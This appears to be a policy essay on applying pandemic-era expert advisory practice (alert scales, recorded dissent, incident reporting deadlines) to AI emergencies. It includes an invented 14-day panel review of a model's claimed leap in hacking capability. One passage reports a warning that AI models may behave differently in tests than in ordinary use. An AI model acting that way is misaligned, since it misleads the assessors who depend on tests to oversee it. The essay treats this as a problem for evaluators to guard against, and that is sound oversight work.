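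WHO's pandemic alert scale in 2009 measured how far H1N1 had spread, but the public took it as a measure of danger. An AI scale could cause the same confusion if it gave the same grade to a powerful model kept inside a laboratory and a weaker one that criminals were already using. Assessors should grade a model's ability separately from who can use it and what harm it has done. They would also need to use the top grade rarely. Helen Clark, who co-led the review of WHO's COVID-19 response, did not want WHO "crying wolf every other day", according to Devex's *Helen Clark*. AI models improve so often that people would soon ignore a panel that called every advance an emergency.

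**Confidence ratings and recorded dissent** need little adaptation for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) already has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus, which goes further than SAGE's usual practice. Governments would have known whether any members shared Tucker and colleagues' view if the panel's Hugging Face brief had included a short dissent.

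The lesson of publishing by default applies only partly to AI. Nobody could use SAGE's estimate of R to make the epidemic worse, but a description of how a model broke into a network could help someone break into a similar one. Developers might also train later models on published test questions, which would spoil the test. Assessors can still publish scores, test conditions and their own mistakes, and withhold the method of attack until companies have fixed the flaw. AISI did this with Zero Energy, and the success counts, costs and set-up error it published are little help to an attacker.

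ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, proposes separating advice from decisions, as Britain does with scientists and ministers. A Scientific Advisory Group would give advice, and an AI Security Board would have the power to order a shutdown. In 2020, ministers had legal powers to close pubs and schools. But the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). If a government cannot stop a release, its advisory panel is in effect advising the company it has just assessed.

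### Evidence that only the company has

Outside scientists could study the H1N1 virus without Mexico's help once it had reached Canada and the United States. An unreleased AI model may exist only on its developer's computers, so outside scientists may need the developer's help to study it. The Next Web (2026) reported that the UN panel found companies still do many of the safety assessments of their own technology.

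Gomez and colleagues add that a developer who discovers a model has been stolen usually cannot see what the thief does with it. Outsiders may see the harm without knowing which model caused it. This is a good argument for reporting the theft before anyone has established harm, which California's law does not require.

Companies might report incidents sooner if doing so did not count against them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It gives the code's deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a 24-hour deadline and a government agency with legal authority to obtain the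 information it needs to investigate. An emergency panel would need similar authority, because a company that controls access can also delay until the panel runs out of time.

Even complete company records would miss some incidents. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state influence campaigns that had left no sign in any developer's systems. A panel that spoke only to AI companies would repeat SAGE's early mistake of drawing on too narrow a group.

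AI models may behave differently in tests than in use, as Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. This problem has no real parallel in virology, and it means assessors need records of what a model did in ordinary work as well as its test scores.

### No background rate, and a moving target

Regulators could quickly judge whether the AstraZeneca vaccine was causing blood clots because they knew roughly how many to expect without it. Some harms from AI might eventually allow a similar comparison. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. This figure does not show that ChatGPT caused any of these cases, and researchers would need to compare it with the rate among similar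 people who do not use ChatGPT. Gomez and colleagues propose tracking such rates and raising an alarm when they rise abnormally, but accept that reliable baselines will take sustained data collection, probably across several companies.

A new capability has no background rate, so assessors can only compare it with the trend across earlier models, and that trend may be speeding up.

An AI model can also change while assessors are studying it. COVID-19 produced new variants over months, but a company can add tools or safeguards to a model in a day. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) called even a yearly assessment of AI a "monumental" task. UN India's *AI explained* says governments face an "evidence dilemma", because the technology may have changed by the time they have enough data to regulate it. Advice on an AI model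 should name the exact version it covers. It should expire sooner than WHO's three-month recommendations do, or as soon as the company makes a substantial change to the model.

### A hypothetical: 14 days to judge a capability jump

In this invented example, a company tells the government that its new model can complete half of the hacking tasks that take a skilled person 120 hours. Its previous model, released three months earlier, could do the same only for 20-hour tasks. The company wants to release the new one in three weeks. Ministers give an expert panel 14 days to say whether the jump is real and whether it would matter outside a test.

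| Day | What the panel must have | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A written question from ministers, members from a standing register, and the exact version of the model | The question, the deadline, and the members' names and interests |
| 3 | Both models, with safeguards on and off, and complete logs of the company's tests, including failures, costs and human help | Whether the company has supplied everything |
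| 7 | Results for both models on tasks they have not seen before, with the same budget | An interim estimate with its range and confidence rating |
| 14 | Repeated tests, a trial against a defended network, and any written dissent | The final advice, the reasons for anything withheld, and an expiry date |

The day 3 deadline is the most important. If the company has not handed over its logs by then, the panel should say publicly that it may be unable to answer, which puts pressure on the company while it still has time to comply.

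While it waits for its own results, the panel can check how unusual the claim is. Suppose the task length that models can manage has been doubling every four months. Three months after a model that manages 20-hour tasks, the trend would put the task length at 20 × 2^(3/4), or about 34 hours. A model that manages 120-hour tasks would be about seven months ahead of the trend. If the true doubling time is three months, the lead is only about five months, and if it is five months, the lead is about ten months. The panel has to report that range, because nobody knows the right trend as well as doctors knew the approximate rate of blood clots.

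By day 7 the new model has finished 14 of 20 fresh tasks that take a person 60 hours, but only 4 of 20 that take 120 hours. The company's figure is almost certainly too high, because a model that could complete half of the longer tasks would do this badly less than 1% of the time. The new model's true limit is probably between 60 and 120 hours, which on the four-month trend puts it three to seven months ahead. According to the logs, the company got a better result because its staff had given the model hints on several tasks.

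On day 14 the panel reports with high confidence that the new model is much better than the old one, and with moderate confidence that it is ahead of the trend. It has low confidence about attacks on defended networks, and says this is because it had time for only a few trials, not because members disagreed. Two members disagree about the trend because they think all models are now improving faster, so this one is not exceptional. They say a rival company's next model would show who is right. The panel sets out options, such as releasing the model as planned, delaying it while software companies fix flaws, or limiting who can use it. Ministers choose one and publish their reasons. The advice expires after 30 days.

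People who favour confidential advice would publish almost nothing before ministers had decided. The company might hand over its logs more readily, and officials would have time to warn hospitals and power companies before attackers knew about the model. But the public would have to trust the panel to notice the hints, and an agreed range might hide the two dissenters' views.

Supporters of publication would release the test conditions and scores on day 7 and ask outside scientists for comments by day 10. Someone might point out that 20 tasks are too few to fix the lower limit, since a model that could complete only half of the 60-hour tasks would still finish 14 or more of the 20 about 6% of the time. But three days is very little time for a useful review, and the tasks would have to stay secret.

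With rival groups, two teams would start on day 3, choose their own tasks and share nothing until day 7. They would then question each other in front of the officials who had to use the answer. This would expose a badly chosen set of tasks better than either of the other methods, but it would need twice the staff and computing time. It also would not protect against a company that withheld its failed tests, because both teams would work from the same incomplete logs.
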